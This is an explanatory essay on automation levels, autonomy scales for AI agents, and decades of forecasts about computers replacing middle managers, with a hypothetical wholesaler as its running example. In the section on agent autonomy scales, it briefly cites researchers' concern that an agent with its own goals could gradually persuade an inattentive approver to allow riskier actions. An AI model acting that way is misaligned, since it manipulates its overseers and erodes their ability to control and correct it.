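### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

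Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that anyone should apply these findings to complex work. In about twenty years of realistic simulator studies of operators who control complex processes, they found that the standard models predicted very little.

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. To these four they added an experiment of their own, then unpublished, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator. The five studies yield 15 correlations between the degree of automation and outcomes such as performance, workload or awareness. Twelve of the 15 are zero. In one of the other three, performance fell as automation rose, and in another it improved. In the third,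 the nuclear operators became more aware of the situation as automation increased, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

This is a serious objection, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The method ranks two conditions as different only if the difference is statistically significant, so a small experiment can produce a zero even when there is a real effect. Experiments with experts are often small because experts are hard to recruit. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the ranking method. Moreover, only one of the five studies, on air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after they went back to manual control, so the studies provide little evidence against the finding about failures, which matters most for delegation.

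Their examples from industry are harder to dismiss. Several airlines told their pilots to think of cockpit automation as a ladder of fixed levels, but found that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations that don't form a ladder. The airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. In 2014 a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger told a workshop that a technical group on automated drilling had discussed levels of automation over five or six meetings. When he asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, nobody said yes.

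Kaber, who helped develop one of these scales, opened the debate with a critical paper that led a special issue of a research journal, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepts that the experiments conflict but wants more detailed models, and would keep the existing ones until there is a replacement. They answer that after 65 years of unreliable predictions, the concept itself may be faulty. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach he had helped create, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could each address some of Kaber's concerns.

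The critics seem right that nobody should use a level of automation to predict how well a particular purchasing manager will do her job, but they have not shown that she will stay alert. Neither side's experiments provide much evidence about the loss of skill over years, since a student who learned a task that morning has hardly any skill to lose. Bainbridge's argument about skill loss still depends mostly on the ordinary observation that people get worse at things they stop practicing.

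### Scales for AI agents

The older scales assume a machine with a fixed job. An AI agent can take on many different jobs, and the company that installs it decides how much to let it do alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. They name each level after the user's role:

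1. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when summoned.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it.
3. A consultant gives advice when the agent asks. The agent plans and does the work, and the user can request changes but may not be able to take over.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for an important action.
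5. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

To show that these are choices, they describe one agent, with the same abilities and tools, handling the same request at all five levels. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5, it finds the data, writes the analysis and delivers a finished report.

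Approval appears surprisingly high on this scale. Feng and his co-authors give the approver less influence than anyone except the observer, though an executive who must sign every major decision probably feels firmly in control. In their example, a level 3 agent might ask the user what sort of report would be useful before writing it, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The level 4 user can still refuse, but the agent has already chosen what to put forward for approval.

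Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems at level 4. They also worry that an agent with its own goals could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to allow riskier actions. They propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. A certificate would not help much if the approver signs everything. They concede that an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

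Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, put capability and permission on separate scales. All six authors work for the oil company ExxonMobil, which reviews its AI projects for risk. Capability goes from C1, a tool that gives a result when someone calls it, to C5, an agent that could run a whole operation in the way a plant manager does. Permission goes from A1 to A5:

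| Level | Nickname | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out the work, calling the agent for single tasks |
| A2 | Instructions on | Ask for advice, decide and act |
| A3 | Eyes on | Supervise the agent's actions, and approve or reverse them |
| A4 | Mind on | Set goals and limits in advance, and handle exceptions |
| A5 | Mind off | Set policies in advance |

The reviewers first rate what the system can do, which sets the highest level of permission it could have. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider the next level down. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

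One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of C4, but the company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise (A2), because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment at the bottom of a well, and there is often no independent way to check the system's answer beforehand.

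These cases show that a large company can hold an AI system below its abilities on purpose. They don't show that it will go on doing so. Zheng and colleagues chose both examples from their own employer and give no figures on errors or accidents. They also expect to raise a system's permission as the company becomes more confident in it. That is sensible, but a long run without errors is also what makes supervisors stop looking. Before promoting a system to A4, the company would have to find out whether its record is clean because the AI works well or because nobody has been checking. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grades its own research work on yet another scale.)

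### Where the scales fall short for a company

All these scales work best for one task and one supervisor, such as an operator with a stop button watching an arm work on a nut. They work less well for a company, and the problem is clearest at stage 4. When the wholesaler's executives sign the AI system's three-year plan, the system is at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten, because it acts only if people approve. The agents that bought napkins at stage 2 without asking were at level 7. On this scale, the company therefore appears to delegate less at stage 4 than at stage 2, even though AI now chooses its strategy.

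ExxonMobil's permission scale also has no level for people approving goals that an AI system has written for them. A plan that needs a signature seems to fit A3, and even at A5 people write the policies. Feng's scale comes closer because it ranks approval near the top, but it would give the same rating to an agent that needs permission to book a flight and one that needs permission to close a warehouse.

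The scales also don't guarantee that the supervisor is a person. Feng and his co-authors define a user as any human or AI that makes the original request, because agents increasingly give work to other agents. At the wholesaler's stage 3, the coordinating agent is the user of the ordering agents, and it can be their approver too. Every ordering agent could hold a level 4 certificate without any person having seen an order. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped plan highly automated nuclear plants, they faced the related questions of whether the crew should deal with many separate agents or with one agent in charge of the rest, and whether talking to it should be one person's job. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. The wholesaler's head of operations, who talks to a single coordinating agent, has made that choice without such guidance.

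The person who supervises an AI system also isn't always the one who decided how much it may do. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, argue that research on autonomy concentrates on an agent and its immediate user. They interviewed 16 people who use AI systems at work. The doctors could overrule the software. The bankers had to explain loan refusals that the software had decided, and in management the software's schedules and recommendations became what everyone was expected to follow. The interviews show how a worker can have to answer for a decision she didn't make, though 16 are too few to show how common this is. The wholesaler's purchasing managers could end up in the same position at stage 2 if they have to answer for thousands of orders but have time to read only a few.

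The combined effect of many small delegations is the hardest thing to grade. Zheng and his co-authors noticed a version of this problem in the system that repairs drilling data. Each agent in it rates only C3, but together they rate C4 because one finds a gap, another works out the cause and another triggers the repair. The reviewers therefore rate the combined system, which is better than rating the parts. But a company can also combine systems that it bought years apart and never reviewed together.

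Suppose the wholesaler uses one AI system to forecast sales, a second to propose the purchasing budget, a third to draft orders and a fourth to write the monthly report for the head of operations. All four only give advice, so they have permission level A2, and she can reject anything they produce. But the budget is based on the sales forecast, the orders are based on the budget, and the report uses the same forecast to assess the orders. If the forecast misses the closing of the hotel kitchen, all the documents on her desk will be consistent and wrong, and she would have to learn about the closing from somebody who had been there.

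## What became of the prediction that computers would eliminate middle managers?

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two professors at the University of Chicago, predicted in the Harvard Business Review article "Management in the 1980s" that computers would reduce the number of middle managers within about thirty years. Their forecast was close to stage 3. Large American companies were then installing their first computers, mostly for clerical work, and hiring more middle managers as they grew. Others have made similar forecasts several times since, most recently about AI.

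### What the forecasters expected

Leavitt and Whisler used the term "information technology" for a combination of computers, mathematical methods for making decisions, and simulation programs. According to Haigh, a historian of computing, they expected it to take over middle managers' decisions, so that most of those managers would disappear and the rest would lose their autonomy.

The discretion would move upward. Researchers, "or people like researchers", would join the executives, and programmers near the top would choose what to program. This enlarged group would spend most of its time adjusting the systems that made decisions and make few individual decisions. Companies would also take back much of what they had delegated to their divisions. Leavitt and Whisler thought executives had delegated only because they couldn't keep track of everything.

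They compared the resulting organization to a football balanced on a pyramid. The ball is the enlarged top management, the pyramid is the staff who do the routine work, and the middle managers used to be around the point where the two touch. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, describe the shape such forecasts implied as an hourglass, in which a few middle managers would rise into more creative jobs and most would sink into routine ones. At the wholesaler, a few of the 32 middle managers might join the executives to design the ordering system, and most of the others would end up following its instructions.

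Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made two forecasts that seem to conflict. In 1958 he and Allen Newell wrote that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity", by which they meant judgment and intuition. In 1960 he gave a more careful answer when the editors of a book asked him whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains that this answer rested on comparative advantage, the principle of assigning work to whoever is relatively better at it. A manager who types faster than her secretary should still leave him the typing if her lead over him in managing is larger. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands, and walking over rough ground. So a manager could keep her job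 even if a computer could do it, as long as the computer was more useful somewhere else.

Leavitt soon adjusted his own forecast. In *The Manager Of Tomorrow*, a talk to corporate trainers, Leavitt (1963) predicted that managers would have to become "eggheads" who analyzed more and guessed less. They would make fewer but bigger decisions and find out sooner whether they had been right. He expected competition to force the change, because "a few damn fool competitors" would always pick up the new methods and everyone else would then have to buy a computer too.

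Other writers of the time predicted that computers would instead spread decisions downward. Emery (1964), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Organization*, thought part of the disagreement was about words. Some people argued that executives with computers could watch their subordinates closely and would therefore leave them free to act. Emery replied that a manager who is free only to do what her superiors consider right works in a centralized company. He proposed judging centralization by how many options a manager has left. A factory scheduler given a monthly total for each product can choose among a vast number of daily schedules, while one given detailed rules has only a few to choose from. This is a good test of real authority for the wholesaler's purchasing managers as well as for a factory in 1964.

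### The total information system

Corporate "systems men" made the first serious attempt to build what these forecasts required. They were staff experts in forms, procedures and office methods who wanted more influence than that work gave them. From 1959 they promoted the management information system, a single computer system that would give every manager in a company all the information he needed, accurately and on time. More ambitious versions of this "total" system would also contain mathematical models showing how any department's decision affected the whole company's profits. Haigh writes that Leavitt and Whisler's vision encouraged the systems men, but that many wanted something more modest than automated management. James Gallagher's 1961 book on the subject proposed that managers keep making the decisions, using information supplied by the computer.

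Haigh found no record of a major company completing even a fully integrated system in the 1960s or 1970s. In 1966, the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton surveyed 33 manufacturers. All were working on objectives for an eventual total system, but none had made connecting its existing programs an immediate goal, and none planned to put a terminal in its boardroom.

Haigh gives several reasons for the failure. The computers were too weak. The programs shared files, so a small change in one could disable all the others, and businesses kept needing changes. The designers had also planned to ask each manager, from the top of the company down, what information his job required, but managers turned out to be bad at answering. Even if they had answered well, the system would have taken years to build and been out of date by the time it was ready.

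Computer sellers had an incentive to overlook this. Their million-dollar machines often failed to save money on low-paid clerks, and a better-run company was a benefit nobody could measure. General Electric's head of management information systems even argued that a system that could be justified by cost savings didn't deserve to be called a management information system.

Drucker recalled in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that experts had said middle management would be gone by 1980. He thought few predictions had been "disproven so fast and so completely", since a boom in middle management began while the forecasts were appearing and lasted twenty years. Leavitt himself conceded part of this in about 1966, when he and Klahr wrote in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that middle managers "have not been swept away", though they added that 1966 was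 not yet 1986. According to a 1977 report, *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, senior managers were in no immediate danger, but computers had already altered or replaced many of the things managers did.

### When computers cut managers and when they add them

In the early 1990s, Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed 16 studies and found that seven pointed toward fewer middle managers and nine toward more.

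For one of the seven studies, Whisler interviewed people at 19 insurance companies and found that computers had reduced the number of management layers and moved decisions upward. Another study used figures for the whole American economy from 1975 to 1985. It found that industries that invested more in information technology employed fewer managers and more salespeople, sometimes after a delay of up to five years.

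By contrast, a shoe manufacturer that computerized its merchandising and production planning ended up with 17% fewer clerical staff but over 22% more managers. In 254 city, county and state governments, automation was associated with more levels of management. A study of 53 state employment agencies suggests how this can happen. When computers took over routine tasks from the lowest managers, their superiors noticed the spare time and delegated some of their own work to them, which made the lower managers' jobs bigger. That gave the superiors spare time, and their own superiors did the same, in a process the researcher called a cascade.

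Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the nine studies were somewhat stronger, but they declined to say which side was right because hardly any of the 16 studies defined "middle manager" clearly. They proposed that the result depends on what the managers do and who controls the computers. A computer can replace much of the work of managers who mostly pass information along and make routine decisions, but very little of the work of those who mostly handle problems that have no set procedure. Executives who control the computers will tend to use them to cut middle managers, partly to save money and partly because managers can withhold or slant the information they pass up. Middle managers who control the computers will tend to add technical staff and responsibilities, because their pay and status depend on the size of their departments.

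| | Managers mostly do routine work | Managers mostly handle unstructured problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Executives control computing** | Clear decrease | Small decrease, perhaps only relative to a growing staff |
| **Middle managers control computing** | Small increase | Clear increase |

The wholesaler could fit either row. If the head of operations chooses the AI agents, and the two purchasing managers spend their days compiling reports for her, their jobs are at risk. If the two managers choose the agents themselves, they will probably argue that the department now needs someone to supervise the agents.

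The explanation fits the evidence, but Pinsonneault and Kraemer devised it after seeing that evidence. Their own case study, of a gas company with more than 1,400 employees, is a weak test. They picked the company because executives controlled nearly everything there, and its middle managers did decline, as the table predicts. But the government had also opened the company's market to competition in 1986, and its profits then fell for years. It might have cut managers even without computers. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a later study of 155 city governments, is better evidence because it has many more cases. The effect of computing in those cities also depended on who controlled it and on what the managers did.

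### The second wave

About fifteen years after dismissing the first forecast, Drucker made his own. *The Coming of the New Organization* (Drucker, 1988) predicted that in twenty years the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and at most a third as many managers. At that ratio, the wholesaler would keep about ten of its 32 managers.

Drucker argued that whole layers of managers neither decided anything nor led anyone. They were "relays" that boosted a weak signal on its way up or down. When a large American defense contractor asked what information its top managers needed and where it came from, it concluded that perhaps six of its 14 layers existed only because nobody had asked those questions before. Drucker's best example of an organization without such layers was the British administration of India, which never had more than 1,000 members. About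 100 district officers reported directly to each provincial secretary. Every month each officer wrote a full report on his four main tasks, explaining what he had expected, what had happened, and why the two differed, and the secretary wrote back with comments.

This worked without computers, so information technology was at most part of what made it possible. The officers also had only a few clearly defined tasks. As the government added services outside their control, such as forestry and irrigation, they lost track of much that mattered in their districts. The wholesaler's head of operations has a similar arrangement at stage 3, with a target and a monthly report, but the officers lived in the districts they wrote about.

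Large companies did cut managers in the 1980s. According to one 1988 estimate, information technology eliminated about two million middle-management jobs in the United States, nearly a third of the total. Another estimate from around the same time put the loss since 1979 at more than one million, including staff professionals. The estimates differ too widely to support firm conclusions, and they don't separate the effect of computers from that of recession, foreign competition and industry regulation, which Pinsonneault and Kraemer list among the other pressures on companies to cut managers.

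One large oil company cut its management by 40%, and within weeks its president asked for a computer system to help the managers who were left. The system then did work that scores of analysts and middle managers used to do. It made the cut bearable, but computers can hardly have been doing that work already when the company decided on the cut.

*The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) later provided better data, tracing who reported to whom in more than 300 large American companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter. So the hierarchy did flatten near the top, though by much less than Drucker had predicted for the whole company. The result is also weak evidence about the layers below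 division heads, where most middle managers work.

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) helps explain why the older studies conflict. The word "computers" had covered two technologies with opposite effects. Software that gives a plant manager better information lets her solve more problems herself, so she refers fewer of them upward and her boss can supervise more people. Communication technology makes it easier to ask the boss, so the boss makes more of the decisions. Among the American and European manufacturers studied, information technology was associated with more autonomy for workers and plant managers, and communication technology with less. An AI system can serve both functions, showing a buyer which supplier to use and showing the head of operations every order the buyer has placed.

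None of this reduced the number of managers in the United States. Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini calculated in the Harvard Business Review in 2016 that the number of American managers, supervisors and support staff grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014, while other jobs grew by less than 40%. Their number relative to other workers therefore rose by over a third. The category is broad, and some of the growth may reflect inflated job titles. But the figures cover all twenty years in which Drucker expected the number of managers to fall by two-thirds, and only a great deal of title inflation could hide a fall that large.

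### The Great Flattening

The current wave of middle-management cuts began before companies could attribute it to AI agents. According to Fair Observer (2024), the corporate world started talking about "the flattening" in 2023, after technology companies began cutting the middle managers they had hired in large numbers during the pandemic. By 2025 the press was calling it the Great Flattening.

In October 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that through 2026 a fifth of organizations would use AI to flatten their structure, eliminating more than half of their middle-management positions. If those organizations employed a fifth of all middle managers, more than a tenth of middle-management jobs would disappear. That is a much smaller cut than the two-thirds Drucker predicted, but over about two years instead of twenty.

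Managers seem to be supervising more people. In Gallup surveys, the average American manager had 10.9 direct reports in 2024 and 12.1 in 2025. With the same number of staff, that increase would leave room for about 10% fewer managers, which is close to what Gartner's forecast implies for the whole economy. But it is weak evidence for the forecast. Gallup's average was about eight in 2013, so most of the rise came before 2025, when few companies had agents that could coordinate work. Much of the latest increase also came from a growing minority of managers with 25 or more reports. Gartner predicted that a fifth of organizations would use AI to make very deep cuts, and an average can't show whether that is happening.

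Individual companies' statements are more informative, though sometimes inconsistent. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each major part of the company to raise its ratio of ordinary staff to managers by at least 15% within about six months. He complained of too many meetings and layers of approval, and did not say that AI would do the managers' work. In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts, and its head of human resources cited AI as a reason to become leaner, with fewer layers. Two days later Jassy told investors that the reason for the cuts was culture, and that they were not really about money or, for the moment, about AI. Amazon cut about 16,000 more jobs in January 2026 and again mentioned reducing layers.

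Google told employees in August 2025 that it had 35% fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier. Many of those former managers had stayed at the company and returned to non-management work. Similarly, one study in Pinsonneault and Kraemer's review found that a company had fewer line managers but the same number of people after it merged two divisions and introduced computer conferencing.

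To judge whether AI replaced managers, you would want to know what the managers did and who or what does that work now. If an agent was already assigning and checking the work before the company removed the manager, AI is a reasonable explanation. If the remaining managers just supervise more people, the company has cut costs and is probably checking work less. In an intermediate case, a company cuts managers because it expects AI to do their work later. Amazon's announcements could partly reflect this. The oil company likewise seems to have cut managers first and looked for the software afterward.

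Executives have reasons to mention AI in any of these cases. Investors may take it as a sign that the company is ahead of its rivals, and citing AI sounds better than admitting they hired too many people in 2021. But executives who really are replacing managers with AI might keep quiet to avoid frightening the rest of the staff, so the announcements could overstate or understate AI's role. Based on the public evidence, I expect that cost and earlier overhiring explain most of the flattening up to early 2026, and that AI explains a smaller but growing part.

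### If the machine can exercise judgment

Forecasts of the end of middle management have been early, and so far wrong about the total number of managers. This doesn't mean they will always be wrong, because none of the earlier machines could do the part of the job that was left to managers. The shoe manufacturer's computers replaced clerks who processed figures, and the company then wanted more managers to decide what to do about the figures.

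Klahr and Leavitt compared a large computer program to an organization, with an "executive program" in charge of many smaller routines. The executive program checks what is finished, interrupts one routine to start another, allocates resources, and passes results to the next step. This also describes the coordinating agent at stage 3 fairly well, but the work being coordinated is different. A routine in 1966 had a completely specified job, such as calculating a standard deviation, while the wholesaler's agents have to make judgments, such as whether to give another chance to a supplier who was late twice.

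Langlois had an economic reason for expecting people to keep such decisions. He argued that, whatever artificial intelligence might eventually make possible, it would still make sense to build machines that were brilliant at one well-defined task and useless at everything else. That reason is weaker now that companies can rent one general-purpose system for many tasks. The system that drafts the oil order can also review the supplier at little extra setup cost, though the history of payroll computers doesn't show whether it would do so well.

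Some of the old obstacles have little to do with how capable the machine is. Middle managers who control the AI budget still have no reason to spend it on replacing themselves. Managers who couldn't tell the systems men what they needed to know may be no better at telling an AI agent. An agent can at least ask follow-up questions and read their email, but it couldn't have learned from email that the hotel was closing its kitchen, because nobody had written that down.

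The cascade of work from superiors to managers seems the least safe part of the record to extrapolate. Managers in the employment agencies kept their jobs, and those jobs became more interesting, because their superiors had work to hand down and no one else to give it to. At the wholesaler, the head of operations could give that work to the AI agent instead.

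## Will managers and executives be automated before or after frontline workers?

Brain and Critch wrote stories in which software replaces managers first, while Drago expected AI agents to replace junior staff first. There is evidence for both orders, but it comes from different kinds of work. The answer also depends on whether you count jobs or tasks, because software can take over half of a manager's tasks without eliminating the job.

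### The case for workers first

Junior work is usually easier to specify and check. When a wholesaler's buyer orders 300 cases of cooking oil, the stock count a month later shows whether the order was about right. When a purchasing manager picks one buyer to train for promotion, she may wait years to find out whether she chose well, and she never learns how the others would have done. An AI company can test its system on thousands of old oil orders, but it may have only a dozen of the wholesaler's past promotions to test it on.

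Automating frontline work could also save more money than automating management. If each of the wholesaler's 160 frontline staff costs $50,000 a year and each of its 32 middle managers costs $100,000, the staff cost $8 million in total and the managers $3.2 million. The company can also run ten copies of one AI purchasing agent, whereas the managers of the warehouse, the sales team and the accounts office do different jobs.

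Drago pointed out that companies can cut junior jobs without firing anyone. If two of the wholesaler's ten buyers leave each year and it doesn't replace them, it will have no buyers left after five years, without having paid severance or attracted bad press.

Executives also decide whose jobs to automate and seldom choose their own first, which protects them better than it protects middle managers. Research described in Fair Observer's *The Impact of Automation on Corporate Decision-Making* suggests that companies run from the top are more likely to automate divisions that face a lot of uncertainty, such as new product development. This lets executives rely less on what their middle managers know. Companies that spread decisions more widely tend to automate stable, routine work instead.

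### The case for managers first

Much of a manager's work is handling information. A warehouse supervisor, for example, draws up shifts, notes who is late, passes on targets and reports what happened. Suppose 100 of the wholesaler's 160 frontline staff unload trucks, pick orders off shelves or drive vans. An AI agent on a computer can't do this physical work, but it could already draw up their shifts.

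*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) explains why software may also improve faster than robots. A robot has to suit the place where it works, so companies end up with machines of different ages and abilities. AI agents run on general-purpose computers that anyone can rent, so an improved version can replace the old one everywhere at once. An improvement in AI would therefore reach supervisory work long before it reached manual work such as loading trucks.

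Software already directs many workers. Researchers call this algorithmic management, which covers tools that assign, monitor, rate or discipline staff. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 such tools. Its paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of American managers said their companies had at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more.

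These percentages overstate how close workplaces are to stage 3. The OECD's definition includes tools that only collect data, so an electronic time clock could count, and many of the tools don't use AI. Tools with more power over workers are less common. In the four European countries, 69% of managers reported software that gives instructions, but only 35% reported software that evaluates workers. Across all six countries, 14% reported software that penalizes poor performance. On a narrower measure, Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that only a quarter of European workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

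The survey also can't show how many managers have lost their jobs to software, because it covered only managers who still had jobs. Most of them seemed to like the tools. About 60% said their own decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and more freedom to decide. But 28% of those whose companies used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. For now, algorithmic management mostly takes over parts of a manager's job and leaves the manager in place.

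### When Amazon's managers overruled the software

Amazon has been testing Full Facility Load Balancing, a system that rechecks about every three minutes where a warehouse needs people and recommends whom to move. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider projected savings of nearly seven million working hours and $193 million a year, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon disputes those figures and says they came from hypothetical models.

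The projection works out to about $28 an hour, so most of the savings would presumably come from warehouse workers' wages. Most of the savings at Brain's fictional Burger-G also came from the remaining staff.

Some warehouse managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls. One asked for this shortly after a pilot began and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended enforcement within minutes, according to newmoney's *Amazon*.

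HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* lists the managers' complaints. The software pulled people away after a brief dip in packages, even though the work might return minutes later. It moved staff out of critical areas and left others idle while different systems synchronized. It also didn't account for what individual workers were good at. One manager asked whether it understood that Henry, who is 1.9 meters tall and weighs 113 kilos, was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, who is 67 and weighs less than 45.

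Amazon's warehouse managers had their own reasons to resist its staffing software. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) reports that Amazon's documents describe warehouses that kept more people than they needed and edited time records to hide working hours. Amazon concluded that good recommendations were not enough, and one planning document made enforcing them the goal for 2026. The company told Business Insider that it was testing the software in only a few American warehouses, that managers still had the final say on staffing, and that the documents recorded early observations from the pilot.

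Whether software has taken over part of a manager's job depends more on whether she can overrule it than on how intelligent it is. If it recommends decisions rather than enforcing them, it is assisting her, much as the AI system assists the wholesaler's buyer at stage 1.

Amazon could measure the algorithm's accuracy by enforcing its recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing those shifts with the rest. The claim in one of the documents that Amazon couldn't meaningfully measure accuracy without enforcing the algorithm is therefore only partly true. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, outsiders can't tell how often the managers were right.

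Early complaints about such software are also a poor guide to how it will perform later. In 2019 Amazon told managers at one warehouse to rely on an older system called AutoFlow. According to BloombergQuint, it also overreacted to small changes in demand, sending workers to new stations and back a couple of hours later. The head of the shipping department thought his team did better without AutoFlow, but the system then improved.

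### How many workers does one manager need to help?

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model that explains why companies have managers. In the model, workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the exceptions up to someone who knows more. Alfred Sloan, who once ran General Motors, described his job similarly in 1924, in a remark that Ide and Talamàs quote: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

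In the model, a manager's span of control is

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

where F is the share of problems that workers solve by themselves. The other quantity, h, is the manager's time per exception, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. The formula describes a manager with no spare time. If she has n workers and each meets one problem, they bring her n(1 − F) exceptions, and each exception takes h of her time.

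Suppose h is 0.5 and workers solve 80% of their problems. Ten workers then bring the manager two exceptions, which fill her time, so her span is 10. If the workers improve a little and solve 90%, ten of them bring her only one exception, so she can manage 20 workers and the company needs half as many managers.

The wholesaler's middle managers have a span of five, which fits an h of 0.5 and workers who solve 60% of their problems. If an AI assistant raises that share to 80%, the 160 frontline staff need 16 middle managers instead of 32. At 90% they need only eight, so three-quarters of the middle managers are no longer needed, even though the company is still at stage 1 and no frontline worker has lost a job to AI.

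Some evidence supports the first step. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of a large company's customer support center, where an AI assistant made the less skilled staff much more productive but barely affected the experienced staff.

Replacing frontline workers with AI can affect their managers less than giving those workers AI assistance. If ten AI agents replace the buyers and, like them, solve 60% of the problems, they pass up just as many exceptions, and the wholesaler still needs both purchasing managers. If the agents are cheap enough for the wholesaler to run 20 and compare more suppliers, it needs four managers.

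The formula leaves out a lot of management, such as settling disputes and deciding whom to promote. It also assumes that workers can tell when they are stuck. An agent might order 400 cases of oil because it was never told that the hotel kitchen was closing, and report nothing to its manager because it didn't detect the mistake. A company that sets a manager's span by counting the exceptions she receives will therefore give her the most agents when they are worst at detecting their own mistakes.

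### What changes when AI joins the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add AI to this model. Companies can rent as many AI agents as they want, and the agents all have the same knowledge, while people differ in how much they know. In their version, whether workers or managers are automated first depends on how the AI's knowledge compares with people's, and on whether the AI can work by itself or only give advice.

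| Type of AI | What it does | Which people change jobs | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic and autonomous (knows as much as a worker) | Routine work | Some workers become problem-solvers | The most knowledgeable people; the least knowledgeable usually lose |
| Advanced and autonomous (knows as much as a manager) | Solves exceptions, and may do routine work too | Some managers return to routine work | The most and the least knowledgeable people |
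| Advice only | Answers workers' questions | Depends on how much it knows | The least knowledgeable people gain most |

In one illustration, an agent that can solve 42.5% of problems does only routine work. One that can solve 85% does routine work and also helps the least knowledgeable people with theirs. The model therefore predicts that AI will compete first with workers, while it is mediocre, and then with managers, once it is good.

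In this model, people who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, because companies can rent a perfect substitute for them. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can direct AI workers cheaply. The least knowledgeable lose from a basic AI agent, which takes their work, but gain from an advanced one, which helps them with problems they couldn't otherwise solve. An AI that only gives advice is better for them than one that works by itself, but total output is lower.

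The order could also differ between countries. Becoming a manager takes more knowledge where people know more or can communicate more easily. The same AI system might then compete with workers in a rich country and with managers in a poorer one.

One assumption that limits how far this applies to the wholesaler is that there is always more work than people and AI can do, so the people AI displaces find other jobs. When Ide and Talamàs instead assume so much computing power that the work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

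The other assumption is that all AI agents know the same things. If that were true, an AI manager could never answer an AI worker's question, so no company would use AI at both levels. This would rule out stage 3 as this wholesaler practices it, with one agent checking the others. In practice, a second agent can catch a mistake if it has different information or is told to look for errors. A company might also have cheap agents do the ordering and send the hard cases to an expensive one. Ide and Talamàs accept that weaker AI can stay in use alongside stronger AI if it needs much less computing power.

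### What has happened to jobs so far

Some of the best evidence that automation can cut management jobs before frontline ones comes from robots, even though robots do frontline work. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) studied Canadian companies that bought robots. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), published by Statistics Canada, used records on businesses across the Canadian economy from 2000 to 2015. Companies that invested in robots tended to employ more people in total but substantially fewer managers, and each remaining manager supervised more people.

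Dixon suggests that a robot makes the same weld every time and doesn't get tired or cheat on its quota, so companies need fewer people to watch for mistakes. The companies also employed fewer people with mid-level skills, such as machinists, and more with low or high skills. Some decisions moved from managers up to the owners, and others moved from managers down to production workers.

These are associations, and a company that is already growing and reorganizing may buy robots as part of that. They also don't show that frontline workers in general are safe. Dixon cites an industry-level estimate for the United States in which one robot replaces roughly six people. Both results could be true if companies with robots take business from companies without them, which then lay people off. In that case, managers would go first at the companies with robots, while frontline jobs would disappear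 at their competitors.

In office work, the evidence suggests that AI is replacing entry-level workers before executives. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2024 study of online job postings by Berger and colleagues, which found that postings for entry-level office jobs fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while postings for executives rose. Ide and Talamàs take this as a sign that companies see AI as a basic co-worker. They also mention research on investment banks, where AI does some of the work that junior analysts used to do with senior partners, and the two groups now have less contact.

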